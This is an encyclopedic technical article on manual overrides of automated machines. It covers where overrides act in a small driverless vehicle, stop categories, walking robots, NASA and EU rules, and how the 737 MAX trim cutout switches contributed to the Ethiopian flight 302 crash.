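# Manual override of automated vehicles and stations

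## What a manual override is and where it can act

A manual override is a way for a person to stop an automated system or control the machine in its place. Trains, aircraft, power stations and driverless cars all have some form of it, from a single red button to a full set of controls. A person may need it when the controller (the computer, with its software or AI model, that decides what the machine does) is wrong, has broken down or is under attack. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors standard, automation should allow manual override, and it should not be able to veto a user's action unless the user has too little time to decide. The standard also requires that a system not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that people have lost through automation, that nobody can run it by hand after a failure.

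The term covers three different powers. Some overrides only stop the machine. The familiar case is the emergency stop, a control that halts hazardous motion but does not let a person operate anything; according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a single human action has to set it off. Other overrides limit the machine. They take away part of what the controller can do, for example by capping the speed, or by cutting the throttle while the computer goes on steering. And some let a person operate the machine, by sending the person's commands to the actuators in place of the controller's. (An actuator is a part that moves or switches something physical, such as a motor, valve, thruster or circuit breaker.)

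A stop button needs little more than a working switch, but it helps only if the machine is safe once it has stopped, as a delivery robot on a pavement usually is. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its crew must be able to fly it, which requires instruments, working controls, a supply of energy and somebody who has practised. Saying that a vehicle "has a manual override" is therefore of little use without specifying whether a person can only stop it or can also operate it.

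### The control chain of a small driverless vehicle

In *OpenPodcar2*, Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026) describe a driverless research vehicle they converted from a mobility scooter at the University of Lincoln. It can carry one passenger at up to 15 km/h. Its control chain runs from the sensors through the controller and its command signals to the actuators and their power supply, and is short enough to follow from end to end.

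A depth camera at the front of the vehicle sends colour images and distances to a laptop. Software on the laptop builds a map, finds pedestrians, plans a path and outputs a message giving a forward speed and a rate of turn. Other programs translate these into motor and steering commands and send them over the vehicle's own wifi network to a control board called R4. The board's firmware, the program stored on it, turns the commands into electrical signals for two motor drivers, circuits that control the amount and direction of the current to a motor. One driver feeds the drive motor through a heavy relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The other feeds an electric ram that pushes the steering rod. A 24-volt battery powers everything through a fuse and a circuit breaker.

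A person can intervene at five points in this chain. In general, the further along the person acts, the fewer parts have to be working, but the more of the machine's own abilities the person gives up.

A person can override the vehicle at the sensor input by changing what the controller detects. Someone who steps into the camera's view may cause OpenPodcar2 to steer around them, or to command zero speed and then reverse if the software predicts a collision. This needs no equipment and leaves all the automation in service, but it isn't guaranteed to work because it depends on the camera, the pedestrian detector, the planner and everything after them. A sensor can instead connect to the control board, so that the override depends on the board but not the laptop. *R4* (Waltham, Perrett and colleagues, 2024) describes a board with inputs for ultrasonic distance sensors. When an object comes closer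 than a set distance, the board stops the motors through a relay, whatever the navigation software commands.

In the controller's software, a person can cancel a destination, press a stop on a screen or switch to manual driving. The machine can then slow down smoothly and keep avoiding obstacles, which no cruder method allows. Reach is another gain. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe a one-fifth-scale driverless racing car with a software stop that travels by radio, so that one button halts every such car within range. The price is that the computer, the network and the program that reads the stop message must all be running. (On some industrial controllers a key switch or a jumper, a small removable link between two pins, can change the controller's mode directly.)

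Further down, a person can replace the command signal between the computer and the motor drivers. AutoRally has an electronic selector that passes on either the computer's signals or the person's. A hand-held radio transmitter sets the selector over a link separate from the car's wifi, so the driver can still control throttle and steering after the computer has crashed. The driver loses the computer's help, including the software that keeps its steering and brake commands within the mechanical limits of the linkages. The transmitter, receiver, selector and powered actuators must still work. A run-time monitor, a separate device or program that watches the controller and can switch the machine to a simpler controller, can act at the same place.

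Cutting the command signal without replacing it needs more care, because an actuator may treat a missing signal as a command. *OpenPodcar* (Camara, Waltham and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the vehicle's predecessor, which kept the scooter's original motor controller. About 1.9 volts meant stop, 3 volts very fast forward and 0 volts very fast reverse, so a broken wire could have sent the vehicle backwards at speed. Camara and colleagues fitted a hand-held release and a relay to cut the power in such a case, and Soni and colleagues later replaced the motor controller.

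Cutting the power to an actuator avoids the ambiguity, because no command can drive a motor without current. This works only if the switch works and the machine comes to rest by itself. OpenPodcar2 does so because an electric current holds its brake off, and the brake clamps on when the current stops. Cutting the power also stops everything else that depended on it, which on another machine may include braking or steering. Goldfain and colleagues left such a cut-off out of AutoRally because of its size, cost and power needs, and they use a relay that disconnects only the throttle signal. That signal also carries the command for the rear brake, so opening the relay removes commanded rear braking along with the drive. The front brake has a separate signal.

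The last place an override can act is the mechanical part itself, such as a handwheel on a valve, a steering column or a brake lever. A purely mechanical control works even when every computer and battery is dead, as long as the linkage is sound. However, the operator must be at the machine and can apply only as much force as human arms can supply. Soni and colleagues replaced the scooter's steering column with a laptop stand, so the passenger has no wheel or handlebar to hold. The handbrake lever remains, but it works through a switch that interrupts the brake's current.

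### Hardwired buttons and buttons that software reads

Two identical red buttons can work in different ways. A hardwired button acts through a direct electrical or mechanical connection that doesn't depend on software. Pressing it might open the circuit that holds a relay closed, so the relay opens and cuts the current to the motor. A software-read button only changes the voltage on a computer input. A program then has to sample that input, detect the change, compute the response and switch an output, so pressing the button does nothing if the program has hung.

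The advantage of software is that it can ignore an accidental knock, slow the machine gently, or refuse to restart until conditions are right. *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (2026) describes a device that combines software control with a direct connection. A circuit board sits between a surgeon's foot pedals and an electrosurgical unit, which cuts or seals tissue with electric current. When the board has no power, relays connect the pedals straight to the unit, so the pedals still work if the board loses power. When the board is powered, a program checks the pedals every 10 milliseconds, rejects changes shorter than 30 milliseconds, and cancels software control as soon as it registers a press. The designed delay before the relays move is 30 to 40 milliseconds. A frozen program on a powered board is harder for any design of this type to handle,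 because the relays may stay where the program left them unless a separate timer releases them.

Standards no longer require emergency stops to be hardwired. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* reports that the 2002 revision of NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, allowed them to run through safety PLCs and their data networks. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that directly runs equipment, and the safety version has extra checks for its own faults. The most important decision is therefore which computer reads the button. A separate computer built for the job can be a sound choice, but the one that the person is trying to overrule is a poor choice.

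Power stations have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables both the automation and its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), warns that digital plant controls can share networks, controllers, power supplies and operator displays, and that identical copies of software can share a hidden defect that the usual testing misses. A plant's manual control may work through the automatic safety system or by a different method. If the fault is in the automatic system's software, only a manual control that uses a different method can be expected to help.

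### Which faults OpenPodcar2 can survive

The last resort on OpenPodcar2 is a wired push button that the experimenter holds down continuously while sitting in the vehicle or walking nearby. Releasing it opens the relay that feeds the drive motor, and the brake clamps on. There is also a gentler software stop, in which a program on the laptop sends a message to the R4 board if the program loses contact with the rest of the software network. The board also sends the laptop a short "heartbeat" message every half second and stops the motors if no answer arrives within one second.

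To drive manually, a person steers with a gamepad while holding down its release button. The sticks have no effect unless the button is held, which guards against accidental knocks. Manual driving depends on the same laptop, wifi link and board as automatic driving, so it doesn't help when one of them fails.

The table follows five faults through the other layers. It rests on the published design and not on fault tests.

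| Fault | Hand-held release | Heartbeat | Software stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses a bad path | Stops the vehicle | No effect, since answers keep arriving | No effect, since the network is intact |
| Laptop crashes | Stops the vehicle | Stops it after 1 second | Fails with the laptop |
| Wifi link drops | Stops the vehicle | Stops it | Message cannot arrive |
| Drive relay sticks closed | Fails | No effect | No effect |
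| R4 firmware freezes | Uncertain | Fails | Fails |

The entry is uncertain because Soni and colleagues contradict themselves. Their main text says the hand-held release is independent of the board's firmware, but an appendix says the firmware reads the button and switches off the relay, which would make the release a software-read control. The R4 design by Waltham and colleagues supports the main text. In it, the button controls the relay's coil circuit, which also runs through a second relay switched by the firmware, so either the button or the second relay can break the circuit. The wiring list for OpenPodcar2 also appears to put both in the coil's path. If that is right, the release still works when the firmware freezes. If the appendix is right, letting go of the button does nothing when the firmware freezes with the relay closed. A builder could settle the matter by raising the drive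 wheels off the ground, freezing the firmware while the motor runs, and letting go of the button to see whether the relay opens.

If a relay sticks, the main circuit breaker can still cut the power, but it is under the seat, where someone walking beside a moving vehicle would struggle to reach it.

The heartbeat also has weaknesses. The board takes a second to react, and at 15 km/h the vehicle covers about 4.2 metres in that time. At the 0.2 metres per second to which Soni and colleagues limit gamepad driving, it covers only 20 centimetres. (Camara and colleagues set the time limit at 0.1 second on the earlier vehicle, which would cover about 42 centimetres in that time at 15 km/h.) More awkwardly, when the answers resume, the R4 board restores the last state that the laptop had set, so a vehicle that stopped because of a brief dropout may set off again by itself if the experimenter is still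 holding the button. The surgical device has a more cautious design, in which software control stays off after a lost connection until someone deliberately re-enables it with all pedals released.

Finally, the relay cuts only the drive. The steering ram draws its power from another branch, so a faulty controller can keep turning the front wheels while the vehicle slows to a stop. This hardly matters on a slow scooter, but it could on a faster vehicle.

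### How overrides fail

An override can fail in six main ways:

- It cannot be reached: the control is under a seat, behind a locked door or at the far end of a dead radio link.
- It is not obeyed: the program that reads it has hung, or an interlock refuses the command until some condition is met.
- It removes too much: the switch that cuts the drive also cuts the brakes, the steering or the instruments.
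- It shares the fault: one flat battery, failed network or software defect disables the automation and the override together.
- It comes too late: the machine does the harm before the person has reacted and the switch has opened.
- The person cannot use it: they lack the practice, the strength or the information to take over.

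## Deciding what state the machine must end in

A designer has to decide what state the machine should end in before choosing a switch, because a more reliable switch doesn't help if that state is wrong. The machine should end in its safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without it causing harm.

The safe state depends on the machine. A conveyor is safe when stopped with its power off. A crane with a load in the air is safe in that state only if a brake holds the load. A cooling pump in a power station may have to keep running because there is still heat to remove after the control system stops.

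The safe state also depends on where the machine is and what it is doing. A delivery robot can stand on a pavement for an hour, but not on a level crossing, and a driverless car that stops in traffic can block a fire engine. Losing power is harmless for a robot arm between jobs, but during a job it can make the arm drop a heavy casting. The designer therefore needs a safe state for each phase of operation, and sometimes a short sequence, such as clearing the crossing and then stopping. The designer can check each state by asking what happens if nobody intervenes for ten seconds, ten minutes or ten hours. A hovering drone, for example, may be safe for ten minutes but run out of battery before ten hours.

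### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power:

- Category 0: the actuators lose power at once. Friction, gravity and any spring-loaded brakes then determine how the machine comes to rest.
- Category 1: the control system brings the machine to rest under power, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
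- Category 2: the control system brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on, so that the motors can hold their position.

A Category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts and works even when the controller has crashed. A Category 1 stop can be shorter and smoother on a machine that brakes with its motors, but it may never begin if the controller the person is trying to override has to command the braking. A common remedy is a timer outside the controller that removes the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

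A Category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the machine can hold up a load or keep a posture, but a fault can set it moving again. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the energy supply to the actuators to be cut after a normal stop. It permits a stop with the power on where operations need it, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

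### Why cutting the motor is not the same as stopping

A vehicle that slows at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. If a vehicle moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on level ground loses drive power and coasts, with friction and air resistance slowing it at 0.15 m/s², it travels 100/0.3, or about 333 metres, in 67 seconds. If its brakes slow it at 4 m/s² instead, it stops in 100/8, or 12.5 metres, after 2.5 seconds. After 12.5 metres, the coasting vehicle is still moving at 9.8 m/s.

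Slopes make the difference larger. On a downhill gradient of about 1.5%, gravity offsets the 0.15 m/s² deceleration from friction, so the vehicle does not slow down. On anything steeper, it speeds up.

The stopping distance in a Category 0 stop, 12.5 metres or 333, therefore depends on what the brake does without power. OpenPodcar2's brake clamps on when its current stops, which is the right arrangement for a slow vehicle. A brake that needs power to grip would leave the vehicle coasting. What the steering does without power also needs checking. Under the European Union regulation, a machine that loses the supply to its power-assisted steering must remain steerable for as long as it takes to stop.

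The delay in a Category 1 stop can also lengthen the stopping distance if the controller fails. Suppose the same vehicle has a spring-loaded brake and a three-second timer. If the controller responds to the stop command, the vehicle halts in 12.5 metres and the timer makes no difference. If the controller does not respond and holds the speed at 10 m/s, the vehicle covers 30 metres before the timer acts and 12.5 metres afterwards, for a total of 42.5 metres. If the controller accelerates the vehicle at 2 m/s², it covers 39 metres in those three seconds, reaches 16 m/s and needs another 32 metres to stop, for a total of 71 metres. The designer has to keep that much space clear, shorten the delay or accept the rougher Category 0 stop.

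### What an emergency stop must do

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only Category 0 or Category 1 stops, because Category 2 leaves the machine able to move. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately resets it at the device used to give it. The emergency stop may supplement guards and other safeguards but not replace them.

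Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It may only permit a restart, which requires a separate command. The person releasing the button may be unable to see a colleague who has reached into the machinery, and the problem that prompted the stop may remain. The European Union regulation has the same rule for emergency stops.

After other stoppages, the regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this creates no hazard, but the return of a lost power supply or network connection must not start it unexpectedly. OpenPodcar2's control board restores its last drive setting when the laptop responds again, which would be hard to justify on a commercial machine working near pedestrians.

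Two exceptions in the regulation reflect the difference between cutting power and stopping. A machine needs no emergency stop if the device would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Separate braking rules, rather than the general rules on stop controls, apply to a mobile machine's travel. Where safety requires it, the machine must have an emergency means of slowing and stopping, with a fully independent control, for use when the main brake fails or has no energy.

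### Walking robots

Removing power from a robot that balances on legs can create a hazard, because the robot stays upright only by using its motors to keep correcting its balance. A bolted-down robot arm, by contrast, usually stays where it is when its power is off.

Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem. According to the project page for *AI-SafeHumanRobot* at RPTU, the university in Kaiserslautern and Landau in Germany, a humanoid with suddenly braked joints becomes a standing pendulum and falls uncontrollably. In a rough model that treats the robot as a rigid body with its mass concentrated one metre above its feet, a small lean grows in proportion to cosh(*t*/0.32), where *t* is the time in seconds and 0.32 is the square root of the ratio of the height to the acceleration of gravity. A lean of 3 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about one second, which is too fast for anyone to take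 over and rebalance the robot.

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that a Category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, because the robot can no longer catch itself or lower itself in a controlled way. Bivans wants the robot to slow down, reroute or pause first, with a full stop as the last resort, and wants its safety system to exchange information with a site-wide controller. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety equipment, and so has a commercial interest in these recommendations, although the basic physics does not depend on it.

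Graded responses all need working sensors, balance software and motors. If the balance software has failed, the robot will probably fall whatever the operator presses. A sensible design is a Category 1 stop in which the robot crouches or sits under power, preferably controlled by a separate safety controller, and an independent timer then cuts the power. People still have to stay at least a body length away, because the robot may not have crouched when the timer cuts the power.

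European law does not rule out such a design. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it must trigger protective movements where necessary. The rule that an interrupted power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation is harder to meet, but a reserve battery large enough for one crouch would help. If the state of the art does not allow a design to meet every objective in full, the regulation requires it to come as close as possible.

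No published ISO standard yet covers these machines in industry. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British standards body's notice of the original proposal, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It would not cover robots that a person rides, wears or steers entirely by remote control. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, the stage where committee members comment on the text. According to its public summary, the standard would address all significant hazards of these robots, but the summary does not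 specify how they should stop.

According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said at a conference on humanoid robots that the work must address falls after a loss of power. *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, indicates that Europe plans to adopt the standard. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer has to justify its own choice of safe state, and a buyer should ask to see the robot's stop tested while it is walking, turning and carrying a load.

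### When a spacecraft's crew may take over

Shutting down a spacecraft's controls in orbit may leave the crew drifting toward another spacecraft. NASA's rules for spacecraft that carry people, the *Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023), therefore let the crew operate the craft as well as halt its automation. Under Requirement 4.4.2, the crew must be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, including automatic aborts and changes of mode or configuration.

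The requirement applies only when the change to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event. NASA defines such an event as the death or permanent disability of someone aboard, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the craft that could lead to either.

There are good reasons for such a condition. In roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, a rocket must hold a narrow course to avoid breaking up or overheating, and the crew usually cannot work out that course without the automatic guidance. Taking over gains nothing if they can only follow that guidance. A separate requirement, 4.5.1, which gives the crew manual control of flight path and attitude (the direction the craft points), therefore has an exception for this part of the ascent.

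NASA leaves the decision to people on the ground, before the flight. The spacecraft's development program and NASA's Technical Authorities determine how to implement the override, and the program records the result in its Human Rating Certification Plan. Technical Authorities are officials who oversee safety independently, with funding from outside the program. Requirement 4.4.2 does not require the crew or the onboard software to judge the condition in flight.

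It doesn't rule out software that does so, however. One builder might provide a switch that always works and train the crew on when to leave it alone. Another might disable the switch during certain phases. A third might add an interlock, in which a program estimates whether manual control would be safe and blocks it if the program predicts danger. All three builders could claim to satisfy the wording.

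An interlock's condition can block the crew's override at the worst time. The program may rely on the same sensors and model of the craft whose errors led the crew to intervene.

The condition also accounts for the danger of going manual but not the danger of staying automatic. Suppose taking over carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and leaving the faulty automation in charge carries a 50% chance. The crew should take over, but an interlock that checks only the danger of taking over would stop them.

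Other parts of the standard limit how far a builder can go in that direction. Under 4.5.1, a system that lets the crew choose only among options from the automatic guidance does not count as manual control. NASA also requires the craft to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after another part has failed. This requirement justifies a switch cover or a second confirming movement, neither of which needs software to approve the crew's decision.

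On the safest reading, the program should identify on the ground the phases in which override is forbidden, record the reason for each, and make the switch work without software approval in all the others. The system can still warn the crew of what they are about to lose. The FAA standard's exception, for cases where a person has too little time to decide, is narrower than NASA's condition.

Permission to take over is of little use if the crew lacks the means to fly the vehicle. NASA specifies that manual flying needs displays, instruments, windows or similar aids, verified in a cockpit. It also needs thrusters that respond, which Starliner's crew could not count on in 2024.

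NASA's *HR-39*, guidance on a requirement for autonomous operation, has designers consider an absent or incapacitated crew as well as a lost radio link. In those cases the spacecraft must put itself into a safe condition without help from anyone aboard or on the ground, so a spacecraft that can be saved only by handing control to a person does not meet the guidance.

### What European law requires for autonomous machines

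The European Union regulation gives a remote supervisor much less power than NASA gives a crew. It applies to autonomous mobile machinery such as a driverless warehouse truck, but generally not to road vehicles, aircraft, ships or trains. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and surroundings, and alert them to danger. Its control system must perform the safety functions even while the machine is carrying out the supervisor's orders. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

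One clause allows the supervisor's commands to work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are operational. Read literally, this applies to the stop command as well as the commands to start and move, so a failed camera could disable the remote stop when the supervisor most wants it.

That would fit badly with another rule, under which nothing may impede automatic or manual stopping. The sensible design applies the visibility conditions to starting and moving, and has the machine stop by itself when the view or the protective devices fail. A manufacturer that also wants the remote stop to work without a view should agree on the interpretation with whoever assesses the machine.

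The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Some notices still give an earlier date. Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), published in October, gives 14 January, citing Cyprus's labour inspectors, but the corrected law gives 20 January. Machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may remain on sale.

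Rules specific to AI will come later than the duties on stopping and supervision, which apply whether or not the controller uses AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for AI built into machinery. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece, describes a larger change, in which the EU has removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write replacements into the machinery regulation.

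### Choosing between stopping, holding and handing over

A designer can use this table for each phase of operation. One machine may need different rows at different times.

| Choice | When it suits | Example | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and remove power | The machine comes to rest in the space available and stays harmless without power | Conveyor; delivery robot on a pavement | A separate brake or power cut-off that does not use the controller |
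| Hold under power | Losing power would drop a load, topple the machine or end a vital function | Crane without a load brake; walking robot; cooling pump | Reserve power, long enough to lower the load, crouch or start a backup |
| Hand to a person | No stopped state is safe, and someone trained has the time, information and working controls to act | Aircraft in flight; spacecraft near a station | An automatic move to the least dangerous state within reach |

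## Choosing which connection to break

When no stopped state is safe, the override has to disconnect the automation and leave a person able to operate the machine. To choose where to cut, a designer traces every command path back from the actuator. Some paths start at a computer and others at a person's hand, and they usually join before they reach the actuator. Cutting the automatic paths before the join keeps the person's powered control working, while cutting after the join removes both automatic and powered manual control, leaving the person with whatever other means of control remain.

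On the Boeing 737 MAX, the switches that disconnected an automatic function controlling the tail also disconnected the pilots' electric control of it, because they broke the connection after the point where the two joined. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, the automatic function kept pushing the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The Ethiopian crew used the switches to disconnect it, which left them without electric control, and they could not move the tail by hand.

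### The paths to the stabilizer

A 737 pilot pulls or pushes the control column to raise or lower the nose. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface in front of the elevators, tilts slowly to "trim" the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without steady force on the column. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB), gives the stabilizer's range as 0 units (fully nose-down) to about 17, with one unit equal to one degree.

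A single electric motor tilts the stabilizer by turning a jackscrew, a long threaded rod. Commands can reach that motor from several places:

- The pilots' thumb switches, on the two control wheels.
- The autopilot, when it is engaged.
- Speed trim, a function in the flight control computer that steadies the aircraft at low speed and high thrust when the autopilot is off.
- MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, another function in the same computer.

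The pilots can also turn the jackscrew without the motor, using a hand wheel connected to it by cables. About 15 turns of the wheel move the stabilizer one unit.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX has larger engines in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down, so that a pilot had to pull harder to get closer to a stall. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only the one connected to the flight control computer in charge on that flight.

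### Nine seconds of MCAS in turns of the wheel

According to EAIB, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 units per second, and its first activation on flight 302 lasted nine seconds. At that rate, the stabilizer would move about 2.4 units. The flight recorder shows a change of 2.5 units, from 4.6 to 2.1. The hand wheel takes 15 turns to move the stabilizer one unit, so a pilot would need about 37 turns to undo that change. At one turn per second, this would take 37 seconds if the wheel moved freely. To keep pace with MCAS while it was running, the pilot would have to make four turns every second.

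The thumb switches were much quicker than the hand wheel but slower than MCAS. The motor runs faster when the flaps are extended, and MCAS used that faster rate even with the flaps up. On flight 302, the second MCAS activation ran for about seven seconds and moved the stabilizer 1.9 units. Nine seconds on the thumb switch cancelled it, a rate of roughly 0.2 units per second. At that rate, undoing a full nine-second activation takes about 12 seconds.

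A thumb switch overrode MCAS immediately. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. If the pilot trimmed back only part of the way each time, the aircraft would end each cycle trimmed further nose-down.

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a review by specialists from outside the aircraft's certification team, traces this to an assumption that the pilot would trim out each activation completely. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and, on that assumption, judged them no worse than a single one. When the board's own pilots tried repeated activations in a simulator, controlling the aircraft took considerable attention and repeated use of the switch.

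### Why pulling the column did not stop MCAS

Every 737 has an override that needs no separate action by the pilot. When a pilot pulls or pushes the column, column cutout switches interrupt any electric trim command in the opposite direction. Pulling back to stop the nose dropping therefore also stops the motor from trimming it down.

MCAS could not work with that arrangement, because its purpose was to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back. Boeing therefore changed the switching module on the first officer's side so that pulling back did not interrupt the motor while MCAS was active. The column worked as before for every other trim command. A pilot who had learned on earlier 737s that a firm pull stops runaway nose-down trim would have found that it did not stop MCAS.

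The pilots could still stop it with the thumb switches, by gripping the turning hand wheel, or with the two cutout switches on the console between them. Boeing and the regulators relied on the cutout switches as the backstop.

### What the two cutout switches removed

On the earlier 737 NG, the two cutout switches had different functions. Baker and Gates (2019) compared the flight manuals in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (The Seattle Times) and found that Boeing had changed the MAX so that either switch cut power to the motor.

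| Path to the stabilizer | 737 NG, left switch off | 737 NG, "AUTO PILOT" switch off | 737 MAX, either switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and speed trim | Still work | Removed | Removed |
| MCAS | Not fitted | Not fitted | Removed |
| Thumb switches | Removed | Still work | Removed |
| Hand wheel | Still works | Still works | Still works |

The NG's "AUTO PILOT" switch disconnected only the automatic control and left the pilots their powered control, while either switch on the MAX disconnected both. For these switches, the FAA's list of differences for pilots moving to the MAX included only the change in panel labels.

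Boeing told Baker and Gates that its procedure for a runaway stabilizer had always called for both switches, so the change made their function match the procedure. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, replied that with the old arrangement Boeing could have told pilots to use only the "AUTO PILOT" switch and keep trimming with their thumbs. He had no doubt that this would have saved flight 302. That is too confident, since the crew would still have faced false warnings and a rapidly rising airspeed, but they would have kept a control they had already used successfully.

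The argument for total disconnection is that the crew doesn't have to diagnose the fault first. A jammed motor and a thumb switch stuck on both require cutting the power, and a frightened crew may not be able to tell which fault they have. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, told Baker and Gates that people pulling on a column with 80 to 100 pounds of force are poor at troubleshooting and need something instinctive to do.

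The FAA's board also defended the MAX switches, concluding that separate ones would serve no purpose under the existing checklists and that crews should not improvise outside them. That follows only if the checklist could not change, but Boeing designed the checklist as well as the switches. With the old switches, Boeing could have told pilots to turn off "AUTO PILOT" first and, if the hand wheel kept spinning, to turn off the other switch too. The wheel rotates whenever the motor runs, so the crew could see whether the first switch had worked. Following this order would take almost no diagnosis, and pilots would turn off both switches only for faults that required it.

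### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The false value set off the left stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude displays wrong. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after about half a minute. The flaps were retracting by then, and once they were fully up, MCAS could activate.

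The table uses EAIB's times, in UTC.

| Time | Event | Stabilizer, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS runs for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up by thumb switch for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS runs again; captain stops and reverses it with 9 seconds of thumb trim | Back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew set the cutout switches to off | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down a third time; the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
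| 05:41:54 | First officer says the hand wheel is not working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Electric trim is back on; crew make two brief thumb inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS runs for 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | |

The recorder did not log the position of the cutout switches, so the investigators worked it out from other data. The recorder logged thumb-switch commands only when both cutout switches were on, but it logged the computer's commands whether they were on or off. At 05:40:43 it logged a nose-down command from the computer but no movement, so at least one switch was off. It logged thumb inputs at 05:43:11, so both switches were on again by then.

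The cutout worked as Boeing had designed it, and MCAS could not move the stabilizer for two and a half minutes. But it left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, half the 4.6 units it was at when MCAS started moving it. To keep the nose up, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 420 newtons). The nose rose when both pilots pulled but fell when only one did.

The engines were still at take-off thrust. The correct airspeed reading, on the first officer's side, was 267 knots when MCAS first activated. It then rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots and settled between 360 and 375.

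### Why the hand wheel would not turn

Pulling the column raises the back edge of the elevators, and the air pushes the rear of the tail down. This tends to lift the front edge of the stabilizer, but trimming the nose up requires that edge to go down. The person turning the wheel therefore has to work against the load created by the person pulling the column. The Air Current (2019) reports Lemme's explanation that this load can in effect paralyse the jackscrew and gets worse with speed.

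If the elevator and stabilizer stay in the same positions, the force of the air rises roughly with the square of the airspeed. An increase from 267 to 367 knots multiplies the force by (367/267)², or about 1.9. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded that high speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on both the column and the hand wheel unmanageable.

The first officer tried the wheel for only a few seconds before reporting that it was not working. Even if the wheel had moved freely, it would have taken about 35 turns to bring the stabilizer back to 4.6 units. A second person turning the wheel might have helped, but the captain needed both pilots on the column.

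Boeing's 1982 procedures for the 737-200, an early model, describe a "roller coaster" manoeuvre for this problem, in which the pilot lets the column go forward to take the load off the tail, turns the wheel quickly, pulls back to level off, and repeats. According to The Air Current, the detailed instructions are missing from the manuals for later models, which say only that it may be necessary to relieve the airloads.

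The technique also uses up height. According to a pilots' forum summary of Aviation Week's article *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots*, a simulator crew could not turn the wheel with the stabilizer at 2 units and a speed of 250 knots. The roller coaster freed the wheel, but the aircraft lost 8,000 feet. Flight 302 was flying more than 100 knots faster and was never much more than 6,000 feet above the airport, so the manoeuvre would probably have flown it into the ground.

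### What happened when electric trim came back

With the hand wheel useless, the crew turned the cutout switches on again, which let both the thumb switches and MCAS drive the stabilizer motor. The crew used the thumb switches twice, too briefly to move the stabilizer noticeably. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabilizer another 1.3 units nose-down. Within 3.5 seconds the pitch went from half a degree nose-up to 7.8 degrees nose-down. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people aboard.

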